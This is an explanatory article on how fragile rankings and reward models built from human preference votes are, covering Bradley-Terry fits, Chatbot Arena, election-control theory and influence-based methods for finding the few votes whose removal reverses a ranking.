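# How fragile are conclusions drawn from human preference data used in alignment?

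## What is concluded from human preference data, and what would make a conclusion fragile?

Human preference data are records of people choosing between responses from AI systems. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better one. AI developers use these records to conclude that one response is better than another, and train reward models that score responses to guide a chatbot's training. Public ranking sites use them to conclude that one finished chatbot is better than another. Either conclusion is fragile if a small change to the records would reverse it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two votes out of tens of thousands changes which language model tops a popular ranking.

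### One comparison

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One response lists eight steps. The other lists three and warns against hot water. The person picks the second. The dataset records the prompt, the two responses (or the names of the models that wrote them), the choice, and sometimes an identifier for the person, who is called an annotator whether they are a paid contractor or a curious visitor. Each such record is one comparison, usually called a vote on public platforms.

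The reason for the choice is usually not recorded, and another sensible person might have preferred the eight steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such choices as ground truth, since annotators work under time pressure and may reward a confident but wrong answer. Marks out of ten would have a different problem, which is that a large crowd is unlikely to share one grading standard. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons for this reason, since anyone can say which of two answers they like more.

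### From choices to scores

To get from a pile of choices to a conclusion, analysts mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. It gives each item i a score s_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, the score gap. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted chances unchanged, so analysts set one item's score to an arbitrary value and measure the others relative to it. A gap of zero means even odds. The higher-scoring item is expected to win about 50.5% of comparisons at a gap of 0.02, about 60% at 0.4, and about 88% at 2.

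The scores are maximum likelihood estimates, meaning that they maximize the product of the probabilities assigned to the recorded choices. With only two items, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of one item's wins divided by its losses. Sixty wins and forty losses give a gap of ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

With more items, a computer has to search for the scores. At the solution, each item's predicted number of wins equals the number it actually won. An extra vote for model A over model C raises A's score relative to model B's, so the order of A and B can depend on votes between other pairs. Because each item has just one score, the scores cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

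### Ranking models on Chatbot Arena

The best-known ranking of this kind is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website that began in spring 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, whose names are hidden until the visitor votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the four voting buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, a tie, or both are bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count towards the ranking if the visitor already knows the models' names.

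By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. The public log that Chen and colleagues analysed holds 1.8 million votes cast up to August of that year. The site reported more than 5 million monthly users when it took its present name, Arena. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts the annualised revenue of the company's paid evaluation service at 100 million dollars and writes that every major lab uses the leaderboard.

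The site first used Elo ratings, as chess does. An Elo rating is updated after each game and depends on the order of the games, which suits players who improve with practice. Most language models on the site don't change, so LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran it, switched to a Bradley-Terry fit over the whole history of votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the change that December. The published scores still look like chess ratings because the site rescales and shifts the fitted scores, which doesn't affect the ranking. On the chess scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In the December table, GPT-4-Turbo scored 1217 and an older GPT-4 scored 1153, which implies that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 59% of votes between the two. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 1112 and Claude Instant 1108, which implies under 51% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

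Votes also carry different weights. Chiang and colleagues had the site pair similarly strong models more often, because extra votes on those pairs do most to settle the ranking. Their fit then weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair would be shown, so a vote on a rarely shown pair counts for more.

The formula handles only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. LMSYS counted a tie "as half a win and half a loss". Huang and colleagues write the same rule in whole numbers, counting a win as two wins and a tie as one win plus one loss. Counting ties this way pulls scores closer together. Adding fifty ties to the earlier example of sixty wins and forty losses changes the tally to 85 to 65, which shrinks the gap in scores from 0.41 to 0.27 and lowers the stronger model's predicted share from 60% to 57%.

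That is a large effect for a rule about handling ties, and ties are common. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 30 to 40% of votes in three Arena datasets were draws. They also doubt that a draw means the two models are equally good, because draws were more frequent on very easy questions, where both answers are likely to be right, and had little to do with how close the models' ratings were. Their ratings predicted later votes slightly better when they were not updated after draws. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) instead builds on older models, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that give a tie its own probability. An analyst can therefore shift a score gap noticeably by changing how ties are treated, without removing any votes.

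The Arena leaderboard gives each model a raw rank, its place in the order of scores, and a rank spread, the range of places it could hold given the confidence intervals around all the scores. Models whose spreads overlap count as tied. The raw rank is the stronger claim because it always puts a single model first, however small its lead.

### Training a reward model

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. The team trained a reward model on 33,000 prompts to predict which response the contractors would prefer, and then trained the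 language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

The formula is the same as before, except that the score is now the output of a neural network. Write r(x, y) for the number the network gives to response y on prompt x. The chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is maximum likelihood again. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) presents this as the standard recipe and notes that the choices may come from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both. Here too, only differences between rewards matter, and only among responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding any constant to the rewards of all responses to a given prompt leaves every predicted choice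 unchanged. If two poems written for the same prompt get 3.1 and 2.4, the conclusion is that the first is better, and training will push the language model towards it. If the scores belong to a poem and a piece of tax advice written for different prompts, they don't show which is better.

The two uses differ greatly in how much data supports each score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares them. On Arena, 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little to fit a separate score to each response, because raising the score of a response with one win and no losses always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. The network avoids this problem by giving similar responses similar scores,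 so a choice between answers about one wine stain also affects the scores of answers about other stains.

This also lets a reward model score responses that no annotator saw, as it must when it guides training, but it makes the effect of a single comparison much harder to trace. If one vote is removed from Arena, anyone can recompute in minutes how the hundred or so scores shift, whereas removing one comparison from a reward model's training set may slightly change the whole network, which could affect its scores on any prompt. A measurement of fragility on Arena therefore does not carry over to reward models, even though both use the same formula.

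### What "fragile" means

People who rely on either kind of conclusion want it to hold for prompts and users outside the sample, which never match the sample exactly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own contractors and researchers. Crowds also change over time. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models on Arena and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, although the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. If only a handful of votes separates two models, a slightly different crowd could easily have reversed their order.

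To test whether a conclusion is fragile, an analyst alters the data, fits the scores again (a refit), and checks whether the conclusion has changed. The analyst can drop a comparison, which deletes it, or flip one, which turns a win into a loss. Flipping moves the tally twice as far as dropping, because one side loses a win and the other gains it. Adding comparisons is mainly a security question, because somebody with a stake in the ranking might flood the site with votes. Huang and colleagues distinguish dropping from attacks of that sort. Analysts drop comparisons after all the votes are in, and a ranking can fail the test even if every voter was honest.

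The result also depends heavily on how the dropped comparisons are chosen. Random dropping removes them by chance, much as if the site had closed a little earlier and collected fewer votes. In worst-case dropping, the analyst looks at all the data and removes whichever small set does the most damage to the conclusion. Huang and colleagues define robustness to worst-case dropping precisely. Each of the N comparisons gets a weight of 1 if it stays and 0 if it is dropped, and at most a share α of the weights can be 0. The conclusion is robust at level α if no permitted choice of zeros reverses it after a refit. With 50,000 votes and α at 1%, a ranking fails if dropping any one set of up to 500 votes reverses it, even if almost all the other sets are harmless.

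The definition applies to any conclusion, such as that model A outranks model B, or that five particular models make up the top five in any order. Researchers call such a group a top-k set, here with k equal to five.

Finally, the analyst can remove everything an annotator contributed instead of single comparisons. The amount of data this removes per person varies enormously between datasets. By Chiang and colleagues' counts, the average Arena user had cast fewer than three votes by January 2024. Anthropic's HH dataset, which developers use for training, had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of nearly 2,400 each. Arena's voter identifier comes from a network address, which a whole office may share, so it identifies individual people only approximately.

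The theory behind the Bradley-Terry formula also gives a reason to look at individual annotators. Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that every response has one true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between these biases follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the randomness in the data comes from which annotator happened to answer. If a few people supplied thousands of answers each, their biases recur and do not average out as the formula assumes.

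The annotators' role affects how much it matters if a conclusion depends on only a few of them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement from those who supply independent evidence and those who have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. If annotators only extend the designers' judgement, the designers can check the work of the three contractors a conclusion depends on and overrule any they think are mistaken. If the annotators are supposed to represent the public, depending on three people casts doubt on whether the group was large or varied enough to do so.

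## In theory, how many comparisons must be removed to reverse an order?

Suppose two responses, A and B, have a and b votes, where a > b. Dropping a − b of A's votes makes a tie, and dropping one more puts B ahead, so the drop count is a − b + 1. This is the minimum because each drop reduces A's lead by at most one vote. Flipping a vote from A to B reduces the lead by two, so the number of flips needed is half the lead, rounded down, plus one.

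If A leads B by 53 votes to 47, removing six of A's votes produces a tie, and removing a seventh puts B ahead by 47 to 46. Switching three votes from A to B also produces a tie, and switching a fourth puts B ahead by 51 to 49. Removing comparisons judged as ties would not change A's lead.

### More votes do not make the order sturdier

Suppose people keep voting, and each prefers A with probability p. After n votes, A leads by about (2p − 1)n. The share of votes an analyst must drop to reverse the order therefore approaches 2p − 1, and the share they must flip approaches half of that. If 51% of people prefer A, the analyst must drop about 2% of the votes, whether there are ten thousand or ten million.

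More votes do shrink the standard error, which is the typical distance between A's vote share in a sample and in the whole population. The table shows both quantities for a true preference of 51%.

| Votes | Expected split | Drops to reverse | Share dropped | Standard error of A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 to 49 | 3 | 3% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 510 to 490 | 21 | 2.1% | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 5,100 to 4,900 | 201 | 2.01% | 0.5 points |
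| 1,000,000 | 510,000 to 490,000 | 20,001 | 2.00% | 0.05 points |

An analyst using the usual 95% standard concludes that A is really ahead if its share of the votes is more than 1.96 standard errors above one half. A 51% share reaches that threshold at about 9,600 votes, because 1.96 × 0.5 / √9,604 is 0.01. If the true preference is 51%, a sample of that size passes the test only about half the time, since its share falls below 51% about as often as above it. An 80% chance of passing requires about 19,600 votes.

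The smallest lead that passes the significance test is 1.96√n votes, a share of the data that shrinks as n grows. With 100 votes, A must win by 20, and reversing the result takes removing 21 of A's votes, or 21% of the data. With a million votes, A passes with a lead of 1,960, and removing 0.2% of the data is enough to reverse the result. So a result can be statistically significant and still depend on a very small share of the votes. The standard error measures how much the result would vary across new samples of voters, not how many of the existing votes must be removed to reverse it.

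When a Bradley-Terry score gap is small, 2p − 1 is close to half the gap. In the December 2023 Arena table, GPT-3.5-Turbo stood four points above Claude Instant. If the site had held only votes between those two models, dropping a little over 1% of them would have reversed the order. On the same assumption, reversing GPT-4-Turbo's 64-point lead over an older GPT-4 would have required dropping about 18% of the votes between them.

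### Votes against other models

A real leaderboard has many models, and most votes on it are about some other pair. Picture each model as a dot and each vote as an arrow from the winner to the loser. This picture is the comparison graph. Since the fit matches each model's expected wins to its actual wins, there is one equation for every dot:

W_i = Σ_j n_ij / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Here W_i is model i's actual number of wins, and n_ij is the number of votes between i and j. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes a method for solving these equations that goes back to a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford. The method starts from any scores, adjusts each one to bring expected wins closer to actual wins, and repeats.

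The equations link every score to every other, so two models can be ranked without being compared directly. Suppose A has beaten C by 60 votes to 40, B has beaten C by 55 to 45, and nobody has compared A with B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. A's odds against C are 1.5 and B's are 1.22, so A's odds against B are 1.5 / 1.22, or about 1.23, which gives A a 55% chance of beating B. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this multiplication property to I. J. Good in 1955 and shows that it is enough to derive the whole model.

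An analyst would have to drop at least nine of these 200 votes to put B first. Dropping A's wins over C takes twelve, which leaves A at 48 to 40. Dropping B's losses to C takes only nine, which leaves B at 55 to 36, and none of those votes involves A. This is why Huang and colleagues let their search delete votes between any two models on the site when they test whether two models can swap places.

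Votes in comparisons with other models can even outweigh a head-to-head result. Suppose each pair among models A, B and C has been compared 100 times. B beats A by 52 to 48, A beats C by 80 to 20, and B beats C by 60 to 40, so A has 128 wins and B has 112. When every pair has been compared equally often, the fitted scores rank models by total wins, because a higher score always means more expected wins. A therefore ranks above B, although most people who compared the two directly chose B.

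The equations also imply that deleting an unlikely win lowers a model's score far more than deleting a likely one. Deleting any win reduces the model's actual wins by one, but it also reduces its expected wins by p, the probability that the model would win that vote. Only the difference, 1 − p, pushes the score down, and it is larger for unlikely wins.

Flipping a win removes a full win without changing the expected number of wins. A flip is worth two drops against an equal opponent, as in the two-response count, but ten if the winner had a 90% chance of winning the vote. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched several datasets for small sets of drops and flips that change first place. They needed 92 drops or 46 flips on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers, and 6 drops or 3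 flips on matches between top tennis players. On WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, they needed 179 drops but only 12 flips. A leader with a lopsided record might explain part of that difference. The search was greedy, so any of these counts could be higher than the true minimum.

### When a single vote decides

The equations don't always have a finite solution. They have one if and only if, for every split of the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other (Ford's 1957 condition, as stated by Butler and Whelan). In the graph, this means you can get from any model to any other by following arrows from winners to losers.

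Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why the fit breaks down otherwise. If no one has compared the two groups, the data give no basis for ranking one against the other. If one group has won every vote between them, raising all of its scores by the same amount always makes those wins more probable without changing the predictions within either group. No finite scores are therefore best, as with a response that has one win and no losses.

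Suppose a new model has 30 wins and one loss, all against weak opponents with a score of 0, while the leader has a long record and a score of 4.5. The new model's score must be ln(30), or 3.4, for its expected wins to equal 30 out of 31. Removing the single loss leaves it with only wins, so no finite score is high enough, and it moves to the top of the table, above a leader it has never faced. Removing one of the 30 wins instead would lower its score from 3.40 to 3.37.

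The same thing can happen to whole groups. Suppose ten older models and ten newer ones have thousands of votes within each group but only two between the groups, one won by each side. Those two votes alone determine how the groups rank relative to each other. Deleting the one that an older model won moves all ten newer models above all ten older ones. In general, the minimum number of deletions needed to break Ford's condition is the smallest number of votes that any group of models has won against the rest. Standard network-flow algorithms compute this number exactly. Breaking the condition doesn't always reverse an order, since a model whose only win is deleted may already have been last.

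Records this thin occur in practice. Hunter fitted an extension of the model, for rankings of more than two competitors, to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Four of the 87 drivers had finished last in every race they entered, and he had to remove them before he could fit the model. Among the drivers whose scores he lists, P. Jones had the highest, 4.15 with a standard error of 1.57, after entering one race and finishing fourth. Mark Martin, who drove in all 36 races and finished about twelfth on average, scored 2.08.

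The result on a real leaderboard depends on the software. Butler and Whelan note that the usual fitting procedures converge slowly or not at all when a score is infinite, and they recommend checking for chains of wins before fitting. If chains run both ways between two models, each model's fitted chance of beating the other is strictly between 0 and 1. If chains run only one way, the fitted chance is exactly 1 for the model at the winning end. If no chain connects them, any value fits equally well.

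Another remedy is to pull the scores of items with few comparisons towards the middle. An analyst could credit every model with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. Removing the loss from the record of 30 wins and 1 loss would then raise the score from 2.74 to 3.43, which is a large jump for one vote but a finite one. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) applied corrections of this kind to the same NASCAR season. Its method ranked Jones and another one-race driver, Scott Pruett, first and second without correction, but eleventh and twelfth with it.

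### How many comparisons it takes to recover the top of a ranking

A large body of theory covers how many random comparisons an analyst must collect to recover a set of assumed true scores, or at least the top-k set. How many comparisons can be removed is a different question, but both answers depend on the same gap between scores.

Negahban and colleagues estimated scores with a random walk instead of maximum likelihood. The walk moves between items that have been compared, tending to go from the loser to the winner, and an item's score is the long-run share of time spent on it. They proved that if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the pairs are random, slightly more than n log n comparisons among n items are enough to make the error in the scores small as n grows. With many fewer, some items are likely never to be compared. For 130 models, n log n is about 630, far fewer than Arena's 1.7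 million votes. But the result describes how the number of comparisons needed grows with n and leaves out large constants. It also concerns the overall error in the scores, so two models with nearly equal scores could still be ranked in the wrong order.

When the pairs are not chosen at random, their bound depends on the spectral gap of the comparison graph, which is close to zero when a random walk takes a long time to get from one part of the graph to another. The number of comparisons in the bound grows with the inverse square of the spectral gap. The two groups of ten models with two votes between them are an extreme case of a graph with a small spectral gap. An analyst could collect another million votes within the groups and learn almost nothing about how the groups compare.

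To get the top-k set right, what matters is the boundary. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, score each item by its chance of beating an item picked at random from the whole list. They define the gap as the difference between the item in place k and the item in place k + 1. Their method is only to count wins, and they don't assume the Bradley-Terry model. If each of n items appears in about m comparisons with random opponents, counting wins finds the correct top-k set almost surely when

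gap ≥ 8 √(ln(n) / m)

They also proved that if the gap may be as small as one seventh of √(ln(n) / m), then for some set of items every method gets the top-k set wrong at least one time in seven, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

Sun and colleagues counted an average of about 26,000 comparisons per model on Arena. With that many comparisons and 130 models, the guarantee needs a gap of 11 percentage points in win rate, while the impossibility result applies at about 0.2 points. Most gaps between neighbours near the top of a leaderboard probably lie in between, where neither result applies. Arena doesn't choose pairs at random, so these figures are only a rough guide. The theorem is more useful for showing that the gap at the cutoff matters. A large gap elsewhere in the ranking doesn't help, so the top five could be easy to identify while the top four are not.

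When an analyst ranks models by counting wins, the number of comparisons that must be removed to change the top-k set is the wins of the model in place k, minus the wins of the model in place k + 1, plus one. This is roughly the gap times m. Halving the gap therefore halves the number of deletions needed to change the top-k set, while quadrupling the number of comparisons needed to identify it.

For Bradley-Terry scores, Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, derived how far each fitted score is likely to be from the truth. The error is approximately

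(actual wins − expected wins) / Σ p(1 − p)

where the expected wins come from the true scores, and the sum runs over all of the item's comparisons, with p its chance of winning each one. Against equal opponents every comparison adds a quarter to the sum, so an item with m comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√m. For 26,000 comparisons that is 0.012.

They also turned this into a confidence interval for an item's rank. They put an interval around the item's score and wider intervals around the other items' scores, then counted how many of those lie entirely above or entirely below the item's interval. If 3 of 130 models have intervals entirely above model A's and 100 have intervals entirely below it, the confidence interval for A's rank is 4 to 30.

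The same formula gives a rough drop count for a big leaderboard. Suppose A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, so A should win 52.5% of votes between them. Assume each has 26,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 129 opponents of similar strength. The gap is then nearly six standard errors wide and the intervals around the two scores don't overlap, so A is better by any ordinary standard.

Deleting one of A's wins over a third model lowers A's score by about 2/26,000. Deleting one of its wins over B narrows the gap by twice as much, because B's score also rises, but A has only about a hundred such wins. Putting B ahead takes roughly 1,200 deletions in total, which is 2.3% of the votes that involve either model but only 0.07% of the 1.7 million votes on the site.

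If the site had only two models, reversing the same preference would require removing 5% of the votes. Most of the difference arises because 97% of the votes on the larger site involve neither A nor B but still count toward the total. As a leaderboard adds models, the votes that must be removed will tend to be a smaller percentage of all votes, even if the top models are no closer in strength than before.

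### Deleting voters from an election

Researchers who study elections have asked much the same question for decades. They usually define the margin of victory as the smallest number of votes that would have to change for somebody else to win. In a two-candidate race, this is the flip count from the start of this section. In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how hard it would be for a dishonest chair who sees every ballot to make a favourite win by deleting voters. Later work added a chair who only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning, which is closer to asking whether any other model could have come first on a leaderboard.

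The difficulty depends on the voting rule. Under plurality, where each voter names one candidate, the chair can work out by hand which voters to delete. The chair can stop the leader from winning by deleting enough of the leader's voters to put the runner-up ahead. To elect a favourite, the chair must delete enough voters from every candidate who is ahead of the favourite to put the favourite first.

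Under the Borda rule, voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below them on a ballot. It is still easy to calculate the fewest ballots that must be deleted to stop the leader from winning outright. Each ballot contributes some number of points to the leader's lead over a given rival, and deleting ballots from the largest contribution down until the lead is gone gives the minimum for that rival. If the lead is 7 points and the largest contributions are 3, 3 and 2, three ballots are enough and two are not. The answer is the smallest of these minimums across all rivals.

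Electing a favourite is much harder, because the favourite has to overtake every rival at once, and a ballot that hurts the favourite against one rival may help against another. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) gives the known results. The first problem has a fast exact solution, but electing a favourite is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. The paper also cites a proof that the difficulty comes from the number of candidates, so with only a few candidates an exact answer is feasible however many people vote.

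| Voting rule | Who wins | Stop the current winner | Elect a chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | most first choices | easy | easy |
| Approval | approved by most voters | easy | NP-hard |
| Condorcet | beats every rival head to head | easy | NP-hard |
| Borda | most points from rankings | easy | NP-hard |
| Copeland | best record in head-to-head contests | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Copeland's rule is the exception in the third column. It uses only the winner of each head-to-head contest, not the margin. Deleting a ballot may therefore change nothing until one more deletion changes a contest's result, and each ballot counts in every contest at once. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) proves that finding the right voters to delete is hard by building elections in which doing so would also solve a known hard problem, covering a set with a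 limited number of given subsets. These elections are artificial, and the right voters may be much easier to find in a typical election.

These theorems do not cover the Bradley-Terry model. Also, deleting an election ballot removes a person's opinion on every pair of candidates, which is more like removing a whole annotator than one Arena vote. The Borda method of sorting and deleting is still natural to try on a leaderboard. It is exact for Borda because a ballot's contribution to the lead stays the same whichever other ballots the chair deletes.

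In a Bradley-Terry fit, each deletion changes the scores, which changes the effect of the next deletion. If a model has 30 wins and 3 losses against equal opponents, dropping the first loss raises its score by 0.41, dropping the second raises it by another 0.69, and dropping the third makes it infinite. The simplest methods based on influence scores measure each vote's effect once, on the full data, and add the effects up, so they would predict three moderate increases.

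## How can the most damaging handful be found without trying every subset?

The sure way to find the most damaging small set of data points is to remove each possible set in turn, refit the scores and compare the results, but there are far too many sets to try. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) calculated that there are 1.05 billion ways to pick four points out of 400, and that testing them all at one second per fit would take 33 years. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) estimated that trying every set of 16 in a study of 16,500 households would take more than 10^46 years.

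Votes are a slightly easier case. Two votes on the same pair of models with the same outcome have exactly the same effect on an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so it doesn't matter which of them the analyst deletes. The Arena dataset that Huang and colleagues used has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Those models form 2,016 pairs with three possible outcomes each, so there are at most 6,048 kinds of vote. At one second per fit, trying every distinct set of two votes would take about seven months, and trying every set of four would take 1.8 million years.

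### Sorting instead of searching

Broderick and colleagues' method, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP), replaces the search over every subset with one fit, one sort and one refit.

It starts by letting each data point's weight take any value between 0 (dropped) and 1 (kept), so it makes sense to ask how the result would respond if one point counted very slightly less. That response is the derivative of the result with respect to the point's weight, and it is known as the point's influence score. Calculus gives all the influence scores from the original fit, with no refitting. If point n has influence score ψ_n, then deleting a set S of points changes the result by roughly

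change ≈ −Σ ψ_n, summed over the points in S

Because this estimate is a sum, the worst set of ten is the ten points with the most damaging scores. The analyst sorts the scores and takes points from the top until their total exceeds the lead. This procedure is exact for Borda elections but approximate here, so the analyst finishes by deleting the chosen points and refitting the model.

The "result" can be any smooth function of the fit. For example, an analyst who cares about statistical significance can use the lower end of a confidence interval and look for the fewest deletions that push it below zero.

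Refitting the model without the selected data points shows whether removing them changes the order. If it does, the reversal is certain, however rough the approximation used to choose the points, and anyone with the data can check it. If the order stays the same, a different set of the same size might still reverse it, because the refit tested only one set out of billions. The number of points removed in a confirmed reversal is therefore an upper bound on the minimum needed.

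The bound can be very loose. Huang and colleagues changed first place on WebDev Arena with 18 deletions, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179. The teams may have treated ties differently and so fitted slightly different scores, but a tenfold difference is a good reason not to treat either number as the minimum.

### Fifteen households in Mexico

Broderick and colleagues developed AMIP for economics. One of their cases was a randomised trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Access to loans was estimated to lower household business profit by 4.55 dollars every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, but the standard error was 5.88, so the effect was not significant. The influence scores predicted that deleting one particular household would raise the estimate by 4.95 dollars, turning the loss into a gain of 0.4 dollars, and refitting without that household gave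 the same gain. Deleting 15 households gave a gain of 7.03 dollars with a standard error of 2.55, which is significant.

The change of sign means little on its own, because the sign of an estimate smaller than its standard error is unreliable. The 15 households are more worrying. They are less than 0.1% of the sample, and without them the trial would have been taken as evidence that loans raise profits. Still, a finding of "no significant effect" is easy to overturn. Broderick and colleagues show that in a large enough sample, deleting any fixed share of the data, however small, can make such a result significant.

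Their results from the Oregon health insurance experiment are harder to dismiss. Oregon used a lottery to decide which low-income adults could join Medicaid, and researchers compared winners with losers on seven measures of health. The winners did better on all seven, with most p-values well below 0.01. For most measures, deleting around 0.5% of the roughly 22,000 people was enough to reverse the sign of the effect.

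The same study shows that an analyst who relies on the sum of influence scores without refitting can report a significant reversal that does not happen. Broderick and colleagues also looked for deletions that would produce a significant effect in the opposite direction. When they estimated the effect of taking up the insurance, two of the seven refits did not produce one. For the share of people in good health, AMIP had predicted that deleting 381 people would be enough, but the refitted estimate was only 1.8 standard errors below zero.

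The approximation works best for small deletions. If the analyst deletes a share α of the data, the theoretical bound on the error is proportional to α, while the bound on the change being estimated is proportional to √α, which is much larger when α is small. In a simulated regression, Broderick and colleagues found the approximation very accurate for deletions below about 2.5% of the data. They don't expect the constants in their theorem to be useful in practice, so the theorem can't guarantee the approximation's accuracy on a particular dataset.

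### What one vote does to a score gap

Applying AMIP to a leaderboard takes a formula for the influence of one vote. Write vote n as a column x_n that holds 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. Let y_n be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and let p_n be its fitted chance of winning. The fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, which in this notation is

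Σ_n w_n x_n (y_n − p_n) = 0

with every weight w_n equal to 1. Now raise the weight of vote n by a tiny amount ε. This adds ε x_n (y_n − p_n) to the sum, and the scores have to shift until the sum is zero again. Call the shift δ, a column with one entry per model. It changes the score difference in any vote m by x_mᵀδ, and so changes p_m by p_m(1 − p_m) x_mᵀδ. Added up over all votes, this lowers the sum by Hδ, where

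H = Σ_m p_m (1 − p_m) x_m x_mᵀ

is called the information matrix. The two changes cancel when Hδ = ε x_n (y_n − p_n). Dividing by ε gives

influence of vote n on the scores = H⁻¹ x_n (y_n − p_n)

Fixing one model's score at zero and removing its row and column from H makes H invertible. A vote's influence on the gap between models i and j is its influence on i's score minus its influence on j's. Deleting the vote changes the gap by about the negative of this difference.

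Oyarhoseini and colleagues use this form. Huang and colleagues print an extra factor of p_n(1 − p_n), which does not follow from the derivation. With H the same, the extra factor would rank a model's losses by p²(1 − p) instead of p, where p is the model's chance of winning. That quantity peaks at p = 2/3, so the most surprising losses would rank lower. The two votes they deleted to change first place on Chatbot Arena were losses by a top-two model to far weaker ones, which suggests that the mistake is in the printed formula and not in their calculations.

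To apply the formula, suppose model A has beaten C in 80 of 100 games, B has beaten C in 79 of 100, and A and B have never met. With C's score fixed at 0, A scores ln(80/20) = 1.386 and B scores ln(79/21) = 1.325, so A leads by 0.061. Because A and B have no games in common, H consists of two numbers, 100 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 16 for A and 100 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 16.59 for B. Deleting one of B's losses raises B's score by about 0.79 / 16.59, or 0.048, while deleting one of A's wins lowers A's score by only 0.20 / 16, or 0.0125.

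| Deleted vote | Estimated change in A's lead | Exact change after a refit |
|---|---|---|
| B's loss to C | −0.0476 | −0.0488 |
| A's win over C | −0.0125 | −0.0126 |
| B's win over C | +0.0127 | +0.0127 |
| A's loss to C | +0.0500 | +0.0513 |

So deleting either two of B's losses or five of A's wins is enough to reverse the order. Refitting confirms both counts. With two fewer losses, B has 79 wins and 19 losses and scores 1.425, well above A. If A instead has five fewer wins, it scores 1.322, just below B. There are only four kinds of vote, and the table shows that no single deletion closes the 0.061 gap, so two is the true minimum.

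B's losses to C are powerful because, like unlikely wins, they were surprises. The most powerful votes for changing which model ranks first are usually the runner-up's upset losses, since some of these may be to the weakest models on the site. The leader's wins are rarely very surprising, because it has few stronger opponents.

A tie counts as half a win (y = 1/2). A model with a 90% chance of winning falls short of expectation by 0.4 of a win if it ties, compared with 0.9 if it loses, so deleting the tie has a little under half the effect of deleting the loss.

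The matrix H determines how far a given surprise moves the score. Each vote contributes p(1 − p) to H, so a model that has mostly played much weaker opponents has little information behind its score, even if it has played many games. If a model has 98 wins and 2 losses against C, the formula estimates that deleting one loss adds 0.5 to its score, compared with 0.02 for a model with 50 wins and 50 losses.

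### Checking the top of a leaderboard

AMIP requires a result that changes smoothly, but a model's rank stays the same until its score crosses a neighbour's, then jumps by a whole place. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) faced this problem with rankings of gene sets in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?* and had to devise a heuristic. They found that deleting under 2% of the cells could replace half or more of the top ten gene sets.

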